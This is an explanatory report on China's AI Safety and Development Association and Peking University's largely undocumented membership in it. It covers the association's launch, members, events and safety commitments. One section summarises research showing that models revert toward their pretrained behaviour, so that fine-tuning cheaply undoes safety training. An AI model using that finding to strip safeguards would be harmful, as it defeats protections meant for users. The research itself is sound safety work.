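# Peking University's role in the China AI Safety and Development Association

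## What the association is and how it was launched in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It launched publicly on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Peking University is one of the eight members, but its role in the association's work is undocumented. It is unclear even which of the university's schools or centres belongs, and analysts who reviewed the association's website in May 2025 found no Peking University experts on it. This vagueness is partly due to the kind of organisation CnAISDA is.

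### AI safety institutes and the network that met without China

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI, typically through testing, research, standards and exchange with other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a detailed study of CnAISDA's origins, distinguishes two kinds of institute. Some deal mainly with present harms, such as privacy violations and biased systems, while others focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced ("frontier") systems, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or a loss of human control.

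Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at an AI safety summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. The British institute opened on 2 November, and the government called it the world's first in its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It would not regulate anyone, certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

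At the Bletchley summit, a Chinese delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology signed the closing declaration, which included a promise to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, Chinese representatives also went to the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the governments that agreed there to build a network of institutes. When that network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

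The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four priorities: joint research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. In *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch …* (2024), the American standards agency NIST announced that scientists from governments outside the network would attend the meeting, and according to DigiChina, some Chinese experts joined individual sessions.

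Observers can only guess why China itself was missing. DigiChina collected the theories they offered in private: bureaucratic friction or the lack of a precedent had slowed Beijing down, the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina thought that China's lack of an institute at least partly explained its absence. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, reports that the Chinese delegation took a less charitable view and saw the network as an American effort to standardise model testing within the West and leave China out.

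Later events suggest that the lack of an institute was not the only obstacle to China joining the network. China has had a self-declared counterpart since February 2025, but the network still had the same ten members in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This proves little about anyone's motives, since CnAISDA may never have applied. The network has meanwhile changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as its members confirmed in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* in December 2025.

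### The steps towards a Chinese counterpart

Singer and colleagues find no immediate sign of a Chinese institute before June 2024. That month the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institution, held a conference with a panel on AI safety. Comments by Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, led several Chinese panellists to speak warmly of the idea of a Chinese institute.

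In July the Chinese Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". This was the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, but it is weak evidence that the party planned an institute. The decision did not specify which risks the system should address, and the official explainer covered employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

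Over the following months rumours spread, and several groups appeared to be bidding for the role. A Shanghai body had launched in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September. According to Beijing Normal University, Beijing-AISI invited core research teams from Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others. This does not establish whether the Peking University team accepted, or whether the same team later represented the university in CnAISDA.

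Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, headed the Beijing institute. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a talk at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly analogous to an AISI. That name is an exact translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name, so the name was in public use about five months before the launch. DigiChina also found a website, first archived that September, with the same Chinese name and a slightly different English one. No people or organisations were named on the site, and in early November experts in Beijing still noted that China had announced no counterpart to an AISI. There appears to be no public record of when Peking University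 or any other member agreed to join.

The choice of members was mostly unsurprising. In October 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* surveyed government-linked Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. According to a note added in August 2025, the survey had covered most of CnAISDA's members. The association's form also had precedents in Canada, France and India, which had each spread the job of a safety institute over several existing organisations instead of creating a new one.

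### The launch

The association's website was online by 6 February 2025, when DigiChina examined it. The site was only in English, had many dead links, and listed eight "institutes" and ten experts whose roles it did not explain. The official list of summit side events already described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

On 10 February, a day before the association's launch event, Fu Ying spoke up for it at a forum of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, where she appeared alongside the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua. According to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University, 2025), when asked why China had no AI safety institute, she said it had set up a network with government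 support that was equivalent to other countries' institutes. Many Chinese departments, institutions and companies already worked on AI safety, she said, and a network would let all of them take part, share information and join international discussions. She repeated in an article for the *South China Morning Post* that the network was equivalent. Singer and colleagues regard her as the association's public champion, although its website did not mention her.

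The launch was an official side event of the summit on 11 February, organised by the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports over 60 experts, more than 150 registrations and an online audience above 140,000. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, chaired the event and presented the association as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 programme for international AI policy. The association would pool the country's expertise in AI development and safety and represent China in dialogue and collaboration with safety institutes abroad.

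The other speakers included Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who stressed the need for international cooperation, and Tegmark, who wanted powerful systems to pass strict safety evaluations before deployment, as medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, argued that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depends mostly on coordination among the major countries that have the technology. He saw a global network of safety institutes as the key to that coordination.

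The extent of the Chinese government's support is less certain than the organisers suggested. I-AIIG's report and Fu Ying both claim government support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation, noted extensive coverage in state media but said no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association. Singer and colleagues find the claim of support credible but cannot say which department backed it. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner.

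### The six-point initiative

At the event CnAISDA shared an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. In outline, it proposed to:

1. build a global framework with the United Nations at its centre and the safety institutes as channels for dialogue, able to keep track of the most advanced systems and curb the spread of dangerous ones;
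2. cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime;
3. agree on risks and red lines, provide early warning of catastrophic dangers, and invest more in safety research;
4. share information on standards, regulation and research among scientific institutions, companies and governments;
5. strengthen technical safeguards through international research networks and expert panels on risk;
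6. help countries with less developed AI to build up their own capacity for governance and safety testing.

The third point goes furthest on frontier risks, and its English and Chinese versions differ. In the English version, scientists and governments are to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version mentions early warning but not thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold fixes in advance the level at which a warning is due, regardless of who built the system or how useful it is. Without one, somebody has to decide case by case. But even the English version does not specify a level, a method of measurement or an authority to issue the warning, so it is best read as a statement of intent. The six points also do not assign a task to Peking University or any other member.

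### The name

The association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name omits "research", puts "safety" before "development" and uses "association" instead of "network".

Both "safety" and "development" in the association's name are politically significant. Balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core themes, and the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "security" and "safety". Singer and colleagues suggest that the name's word order may be reversed deliberately, with safety first for foreign audiences and development first for domestic ones. That is plausible, but the organisers did not order the words consistently. I-AIIG's English report on the launch uses "China AI Development and Safety Association" in its headline and "China AI Safety and Development Association" in its last paragraph.

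Singer and colleagues also give a practical reason for the word "association": a second "network" would have invited confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The English preamble to the six points likewise has "institutes and associations" where the Chinese has institutes and research networks. Fu Ying kept to "network" in English, which is more accurate, since an association would normally have officers and a secretariat. Shortly after the launch, Geopolitechs described CnAISDA as a loose network with neither a secretariat nor an executive body. An institution can belong to such a network without taking on any particular duty, so very little can be inferred about what Peking University does from its place on the list.

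### The eight members

Concordia AI sorts the founding members into three groups.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Peking University; Tsinghua University; Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); Shanghai AI Laboratory; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Government think tanks | China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID); China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |

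Both think tanks come under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The two city-level bodies launched in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 are not members, although Zeng Yi's own institute at the Academy of Sciences is.

The membership seems to have been stable. The same eight names appear in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) on an event that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai in July 2026. That list specifies the Institute of Automation for the Academy of Sciences, but names Peking and Tsinghua only as universities. Tsinghua's participants are easy to identify because I-AIIG co-organised the launch and, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out, the association's official address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua.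 The entry for Peking University has no similar indication of who is involved.

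## How Peking University appears in the association's lists and events

The evidence that Peking University belongs to CnAISDA is consistent, but almost all of it comes from the association itself or from Tsinghua. There is far less evidence that the university has done anything as a member. Published accounts of the association's launch and of its two largest known events since name no participants from Peking University.

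### Institute, member and initiator

The most direct record is the association's own website, which listed Peking University among its constituent "institutes" when DigiChina examined it in February 2025. The word is odd for a large university with many schools and centres. The site gave only the university's name, as the list of July 2026 still did. This could mean that Peking University joined as a whole, or that only part of it joined and nobody thought it necessary to specify which.

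Tsinghua's I-AIIG called the same organisations "members" in its report on the Paris launch. Its list was less precise than the website's. I-AIIG named the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead of the academy's Institute of Automation, and ended the list with "etc.", which may mean there were others. Since I-AIIG did not always specify which part of an institution it meant, the name "Peking University" alone is poor evidence that the entire university takes part.

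The strongest and most recent description of Peking University's role comes from I-AIIG, which wrote in July 2026 that leading universities, research institutions and think tanks, including Peking University, had jointly "initiated" the association. The word implies that the university helped to start the association rather than joining it later. But it appears in a general description of CnAISDA at the end of an event report, written 17 months after the launch, and applies equally to all eight organisations. It does not show whether Peking University proposed the association, helped to design it or only agreed to let its name be used.

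The order of the names doesn't clarify Peking University's role either. The university comes second, after Tsinghua, in both of I-AIIG's lists, but both lists put universities first. The website's order, as DigiChina reproduced it, is alphabetical.

Taken together, these records establish formal membership from February 2025 to July 2026.

### The ten experts on the website

The website also presented ten experts, none of them from Peking University. Singer and colleagues sorted the experts by institution, using the site as of 28 May 2025, and marked Peking University's participating unit as unclear. Their table lists Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who spoke at the launch, under two institutions, but he counts as one of the ten.

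The absence of Peking University scholars from the association's list of ten experts is more informative than a missing name in a press report, because the association chose the experts itself. If the university had a leading part in the work, one would expect the list to include at least one of its scholars. But the association did not explain what the list was for, and the significance of the absence depends on that. DigiChina noted that many of the ten were famous AI researchers with leadership positions at the member institutions. The list therefore looks more like a display of prominent supporters than a staff list. A less famous researcher at Peking University could be doing a good deal for the association without being listed, and a listed expert might be doing very little.

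The list may also have changed since May 2025.

### The university's own silence

Peking University seems to have published nothing about its membership, in English or Chinese. A mention could have appeared in *网信工作动态* (2025), the university's digest of its work on networks and information technology. The issue dated 28 February 2025 covers the two months around the Paris launch and draws on the websites and social media accounts of units across the university. Its items on governance and academic exchange include a survey of how the university uses AI and the opening of a joint laboratory for intelligent software, but nothing on CnAISDA.

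This is weak evidence because the digest mostly covers campus computing, such as a new version of the university's phone app, and its editors could easily have considered a diplomatic event in Paris outside their subject. An institution can also belong to a network for years without announcing it.

The think tank CAICT, by contrast, has publicly described itself as a member of the association and explained what it intends to do in that role. Its statement was about a set of company safety commitments that the association released in Shanghai in July 2025.

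### Who appeared at the events

I-AIIG published reports on the Paris launch and on a closed session in Shanghai in July 2026. The most detailed account of the event between them, a plenary at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), is *Special Edition*, Concordia AI's newsletter issue on the conference. The table lists everyone from a member institution whom these accounts name as a notable participant or speaker.

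| Event | Named participants from member institutions | Peking University |
|---|---|---|
| Paris launch, 11 February 2025 | Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Shen Weixing, Tang Jie; CAICT: Wei Liang | Scholars present, none named |
| WAIC plenary, 26 July 2025 | Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan; CAICT: Yu Xiaohui; CCID: Zhang Li | Nobody named |
| WAIC closed session, 18 July 2026 | Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Xu Wei; Shanghai AI Laboratory: Xu Jia | Nobody named |

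Five of these nine people are from Tsinghua. The table lists no one from Peking University, but it also lists no one from two other members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Institute of Automation. The table is therefore better evidence of Tsinghua's prominence than of unusual inactivity at Peking University.

Of the three reports, only the Paris one mentions Peking University among the participants. According to I-AIIG, "senior experts and scholars" from the university joined discussions on international cooperation in AI governance. The same sentence mentions Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, which are not members, so taking part did not imply membership. I-AIIG did not name the Peking University scholars or say that they spoke for the association.

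### The plenary of July 2025

WAIC takes place in Shanghai every July and is China's most prominent AI conference. Premier Li Qiang, the country's second-ranking official, opened the 2025 edition. It included more than 100 smaller forums, but Concordia AI considers the main forum and two plenaries especially authoritative. CnAISDA organised one of those plenaries, on development and safety. This was WAIC's first session at that level devoted explicitly to AI safety, and the association's first major publicised activity since Paris. The state broadcaster's notice, CGTN's *Live* (2025), announced "leading scholars, researchers and industry leaders" but named none of them.

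The session lasted three hours. Besides the people in the table, Concordia AI names the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist David Patterson. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI thought the warning was significant because CAICT advises the government and helps write China's technical standards.

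CAICT counted more than 20 leading experts at the plenary, in an account that the Chinese security news site Secrss reposted as *中国人工智能安全承诺框架*. Concordia AI named only seven notable participants. Someone from Peking University may have been among the others, though evidently not in a role that Concordia AI considered notable.

Two officials gave speeches. Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, called for a global consensus on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

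Huo's statement confirms that the association had official backing, which only the organisers had claimed at the launch. It also fits the suggestion by Singer and colleagues, published about six weeks earlier, that the commission was the department behind the association. But Huo referred only to "the government", so his employer is only circumstantial evidence of the commission's role. Official support for the association also does not imply that the government gave Peking University a task.

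**The company commitments.** The plenary's most concrete result was the "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework". It is an updated version of voluntary promises that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body whose secretariat CAICT runs, had released in December 2024. Companies that sign undertake to:

1. appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and manage risks throughout a system's development and use;
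2. have testers attack each model before its release or update, in search of failures;
3. protect training data from tampering and users' data from unauthorised access or disclosure;
4. monitor the software and hardware that run their AI systems, and prepare for security incidents;
5. disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they may carry;
6. do frontier safety research and assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations;
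7. take part in international exchanges on AI safety and help the public to understand and use AI.

The first five commitments are unchanged from 2024, and the seventh is new. The sixth previously covered advancing frontier safety research and now also covers preventing frontier risks. Concordia AI points out that the new version does not define those risks and drops the earlier references to AI agents and to AI in physical machines such as robots. Companies could therefore do very different amounts of work and still claim to have kept the sixth commitment.

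It is not entirely clear who signed. Concordia AI reports that five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joined the original 17 companies, which would make 22. But AI Frontiers noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was absent from the second round. If DeepSeek was among the original 17, the two accounts can both be right only if the new website carried over the old names without asking the companies to sign again.

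It is unclear whether signing the commitments changes what a company does. The website summarises 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found these fairly generic and uninformative about individual companies. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the earlier international safety commitments, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, had fulfilled them.

Peking University's connection with the framework is formal at best. According to the preamble, the "members" of CnAISDA launched the commitments under CAICT's leadership. Read literally, that includes Peking University. But CAICT's account of the release names only its own head and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, followed by 等单位, "and other units". The Chinese phrase can end either a partial list or a complete one, so it is unclear whether anyone from Peking University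 took part.

CAICT is responsible for the follow-up. It promised, "as a member" of the association and as the alliance's secretariat, to work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing whether they keep their promises. The commitments concern companies that develop and deploy AI, and include no specific tasks for universities.

### The closed session of July 2026

A year later the association returned to WAIC with a smaller event. The conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2026, and according to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi Jinping gave the keynote address. CnAISDA held a closed-door session on the evening of 18 July on frontier AI evaluation, safety standards and international cooperation.

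I-AIIG lists four co-hosts for the CnAISDA event. Three were parts of Tsinghua: I-AIIG itself, the Center for International Security and Strategy, and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which Yao directs. The fourth was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, which is not a member of the association. Most of the members, including Peking University, are not listed as hosts.

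Yao opened the session with his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. He distinguished between the dangers of misuse, loss of control over systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xue Lan then spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, the deputy director of Yao's institute, spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Maturity models generally grade organisations by how well developed their procedures are, but I-AIIG gave no details of this one.

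In these talks, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented their own work on evaluation and standards, which gives some idea of what these two members contribute. There is no comparable record of a Peking University project at a CnAISDA event.

Speaker lists mainly measure public prominence. More than 70 people attended the session, including Chinese experts in technology, law and policy, delegates from countries including the United Kingdom and the United States, and science officials from foreign embassies. I-AIIG named four of them. Peking University could have sent several people or helped to prepare the session without any public record of it. Participants in the open discussion also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, but I-AIIG did not report what anyone said about it.

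## Peking University's AI safety scholars and their documented affiliations

Several scholars at Peking University could plausibly be behind its membership of CnAISDA. The most obvious candidate is Yang Yaodong, who runs a university centre on AI safety and works with several outside organisations. But these scholars' known posts are all at the university or in bodies other than CnAISDA, so they do not show that any of the scholars has a role in the association.

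### Yang Yaodong and the Center for AI Safety and Governance

Among the university's units, the Center for AI Safety and Governance has the subject closest to the association's. According to Peking University's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences*, the centre combines computer science, law and ethics, and its core mission is to prevent and manage the risks of cutting-edge AI. It also develops AI products for legal work. Zhang Ping, a law professor, is the director, and Yang is the executive director. Zhang still held the post in June 2026, according to Peking University iGCU's *Building Artificial Intelligence Guardrails* (2026). The university's description of the centre does not mention CnAISDA.

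Yang is an assistant professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to which the centre belongs. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile of him as a 2024–2025 fellow, adds that he was chief scientist for language model safety at BAAI, a member of CnAISDA. It is unclear whether he still holds that position. He is also chief scientist of a language model safety centre the university runs in Shanghai, according to Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, an undated page that mostly advertises the centre's value to businesses.

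Yang's best-documented international role is in the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, leads the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. In July 2025 the World Internet Conference listed Yang as one of twelve invited experts. Its separate list of member organisations included CAICT, Nankai University and Renmin University, but not Peking University. Yang therefore took part as an individual, although the organisers identified him by his university posts.

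Yang was still involved in November 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists him and Sebastian Sunday Grève as contributors from Peking University, with a disclaimer that the findings do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country. An earlier World Internet Conference report from the same programme also listed Yang under Peking University, despite his BAAI post, and listed Bu Yuyan under BAAI.

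### What Yang's group could contribute

Yang's group does research that would be useful to a safety institute. Its most prominent recent paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2025), examines why a model's safety training is so easy to undo. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. All ten authors were at Peking University, and Yang was the corresponding author.

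Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Ji and colleagues argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. In their account, pretrained models tend to keep their original behaviour ("resistance"), and models that have had more alignment training revert faster when somebody trains them in the opposite direction ("rebound").

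The theory treats a model as a program that compresses several datasets at once with limited capacity. Predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent, so the compression of a dataset measures how well the model has learned it. Suppose the pretraining data are *k* times as large as the alignment data, and somebody then fine-tunes the model on a small third dataset. The main theorem is

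dγ(alignment)/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ(pretraining)/d*l*)

Here γ measures how poorly the model compresses each dataset, *l* is the size of the third dataset relative to the alignment data, and Θ means "of the same order as". In other words, the model loses its alignment about *k* times as fast as it loses what it learned in pretraining. Since *k* is usually very large, a little new data can do a lot of damage to the alignment. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The result depends on the assumption that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which they acknowledge as the theory's main limitation.

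To test for resistance, they took three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three fine-tuning datasets, and saved each model at three successive stages of fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Returning to an earlier stage was easier, with a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. The margins ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to fairly large (0.2268 against 0.3229), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

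To test for rebound, the group fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, such as safe answers to users' questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (the group compared versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining data.

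These models are far smaller than today's frontier systems, and the group could not afford to test elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment. If the effect holds at the frontier, it matters most for models that anyone can download and modify. Ji and colleagues warn that better methods of reversing alignment would make it much cheaper to remove such a model's safeguards. A company could then test a model before release, as it promised under the CnAISDA framework, and still learn little about the copies that users later retrain.

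A more recent study from the group, *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tested "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It used 5,000 prompts of increasing complexity, annotated by 50 people, with questions about incomplete or misleading images. The reasoning models were more prone than faster chat models to invent plausible but false details. They tended to pursue one flawed premise in depth, while the faster models considered more possibilities and were more cautious. An evaluator who tested reasoning models only on mathematics, where they do well, would miss this weakness.

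Peking University could bring this kind of expertise to CnAISDA, but neither study is evidence that it has. The first version of the elasticity paper came out in June 2024, eight months before the association's launch.

### Huang Tiejun, Zhu Songchun and other candidates

Huang Tiejun has the most direct link to the leadership of another association member. Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes him as the head of BAAI and a professor at Peking University, and counts him among the Chinese scientists who have been most vocal about safety. His absence from the association's ten experts is more surprising than Yang's, because the list was weighted towards famous researchers in leading positions. The association could have listed him under either institution.

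Huang's current position at BAAI is uncertain. The latest dated evidence is from November 2025, when *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, listed him as a senior adviser from Peking University. The survey does not mention BAAI, but it also omits Yang's post there, so this does not show that Huang had stepped down.

Zhu Songchun is the obvious candidate by rank, as dean of the institute where Yang works, but the dates of his deanship are hard to establish. In April 2025 Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology reported that he gave a keynote speech at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and received a national award as a model worker, but its headlines called him only "professor". In June 2026 iGCU named a vice dean of the institute, Li Bo, at a meeting on AI governance and did not mention Zhu. As dean, Zhu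 could have signed the university up for CnAISDA without doing any of the work himself. His recent papers with Yang are not mainly about safety. For example, *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand social interactions in videos.

The representative need not be a computer scientist. Much of CnAISDA's known activity is diplomatic, and the university has a separate project on AI diplomacy. In January 2026 its Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU) and the investment firm Qiming Venture Partners launched a study on building a global consensus about AI "guardrails", led by Wang Dong, a professor of international studies. Wei Kai of CAICT spoke at the launch (Peking University iGCU, 2026), and Zhang Ping and a researcher from the Institute of Automation attended a review meeting in June. People from three CnAISDA members therefore worked together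 on AI governance, but iGCU's accounts of the two meetings do not mention the association.

### The university's part in two Beijing safety bodies

Peking University's role in the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment is much better documented than its role in CnAISDA. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems aligned even when they become more capable than people. Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* names the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the leading institution, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founding partners. The laboratory has over 50 researchers in fields from AI and brain science to ethics. It aims to combine outside supervision of AI systems with changes to their internal mechanisms, and to develop a "Beijing Approach" to keeping them under control.

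The laboratory debuted on 29 March 2025, about seven weeks after CnAISDA's launch, at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. It joined six other laboratories in a city-wide group for research on AI safety and governance. Peking University does not appear to lead the laboratory. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists Zeng Yi as director, and Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* lists Liu Chao, of that university, as deputy director. Zeng's position may have changed, since by November 2026 the World Internet Conference listed him under Renmin University and Beijing-AISI instead of the Academy of Sciences.

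Beijing-AISI is a separate organisation, supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to Beijing Normal University. At least one Peking University scholar seems to have accepted its invitation to the university's research teams. *Redefining Superalignment* (Zeng, Zhao et al., April 2025) lists three affiliations for Yang: the Key Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It lists only the Key Laboratory and the Institute for Liang Yitao, another Peking University researcher. An affiliation on a paper can mean anything from a regular job to an occasional collaboration, so it does not show how much Yang does at Beijing-AISI.

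Neither the laboratory nor Beijing-AISI is a member of CnAISDA, although both draw on institutions that are members. Scholars from these institutions who work together on AI safety might therefore be doing so through any of several organisations.

The published record names Peking University scholars for both Beijing bodies but not for CnAISDA, even though the association has been public for longer than the laboratory. This is a modest reason to think that the university is less active in CnAISDA. However, researchers have to list their affiliations on papers, and membership of a loose network rarely counts as one, so the record might not show scholars' involvement in CnAISDA.

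### Why an affiliation does not make a representative

There is no evidence that Peking University takes part in CnAISDA through its AI safety researchers, so its membership does not show that Yang or his centre is the participating unit, even though Yang leads prominent AI safety research there. The university's central administration could have joined on behalf of the whole institution, or the law school or the School of International Studies could be responsible. Possibly no one in particular is responsible, since the association seems to require little of its members.

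Even if the premise were true, it would not single out Yang, because Zhang Ping ranks above him at the centre and Zhu is more senior at the institute. If Yang did work for CnAISDA, he might be doing so on behalf of BAAI, and his work would then not be evidence of Peking University's role.

His connections with people in the association do not establish an affiliation with it. The advisers to the survey *AI Deception* included Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi as well as Yang and Huang. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists Yao and Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders, though it misdates the association's founding to June 2025. But the survey also had advisers from Oxford and Hong Kong, and China's AI safety community is small enough that most of its prominent researchers have probably worked together.

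Yang's affiliations are weak evidence of a role in CnAISDA, mainly because he would still run the centre, publish on alignment and advise the World Internet Conference if he had none. His absence from the association's list of experts is more informative, and makes a role slightly less likely. Xue Lan's involvement does not have to be inferred, because he chaired the association's launch.

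## What outside analysts say about the membership and its functions

Outside analysts broadly agree that CnAISDA represents China in international discussions of AI safety, while some of its members independently test models and help write standards. None of the main analyses describes a specific role for Peking University in the association, and those that mention the university do little more than list it as a member.

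### Where the analysts got their information

These analyses rest on fewer independent sources than their number suggests. DigiChina wrote five days before the launch and had little information beyond the association's website, the summit's programme and a few references on Chinese social media. Concordia AI, which took part in the Paris summit, described the launch in its newsletter but left open whether the association had a domestic mandate, how it was related to the government, and whether it could test AI systems for safety.

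The most thorough investigation is by Singer and colleagues, who published it in June 2025 after conducting dozens of interviews and surveying hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Their update in AI Frontiers that October added what had happened at WAIC but relied largely on the same research.

Later writers also rely on the 2025 study. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing on talks between the United States and China, cites the study for the claim that the network itself does not test models. MIRI cites it for the names of the association's leaders, and may have mistakenly dated the association's founding to June 2025 because the study was published that month. The agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially about the association's activities since mid-2025.

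### The four functions of a safety institute

The table compares CnAISDA with its members on the usual functions of an AI safety institute.

| Function | CnAISDA itself | Members that do it separately | Role analysts give Peking University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | No known tests | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Tsinghua | None |
| Safety research | No known research team | Tsinghua, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | None |
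| Standards | Company commitments in 2025; a promise of further work in 2026 | CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory | None |
| International exchange | Its main function | Tsinghua, BAAI | None |

**Model evaluation.** The British institute planned from the start to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to launch a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA did similar testing, though its members CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI did. Some of their tests look for content that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image. Others check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

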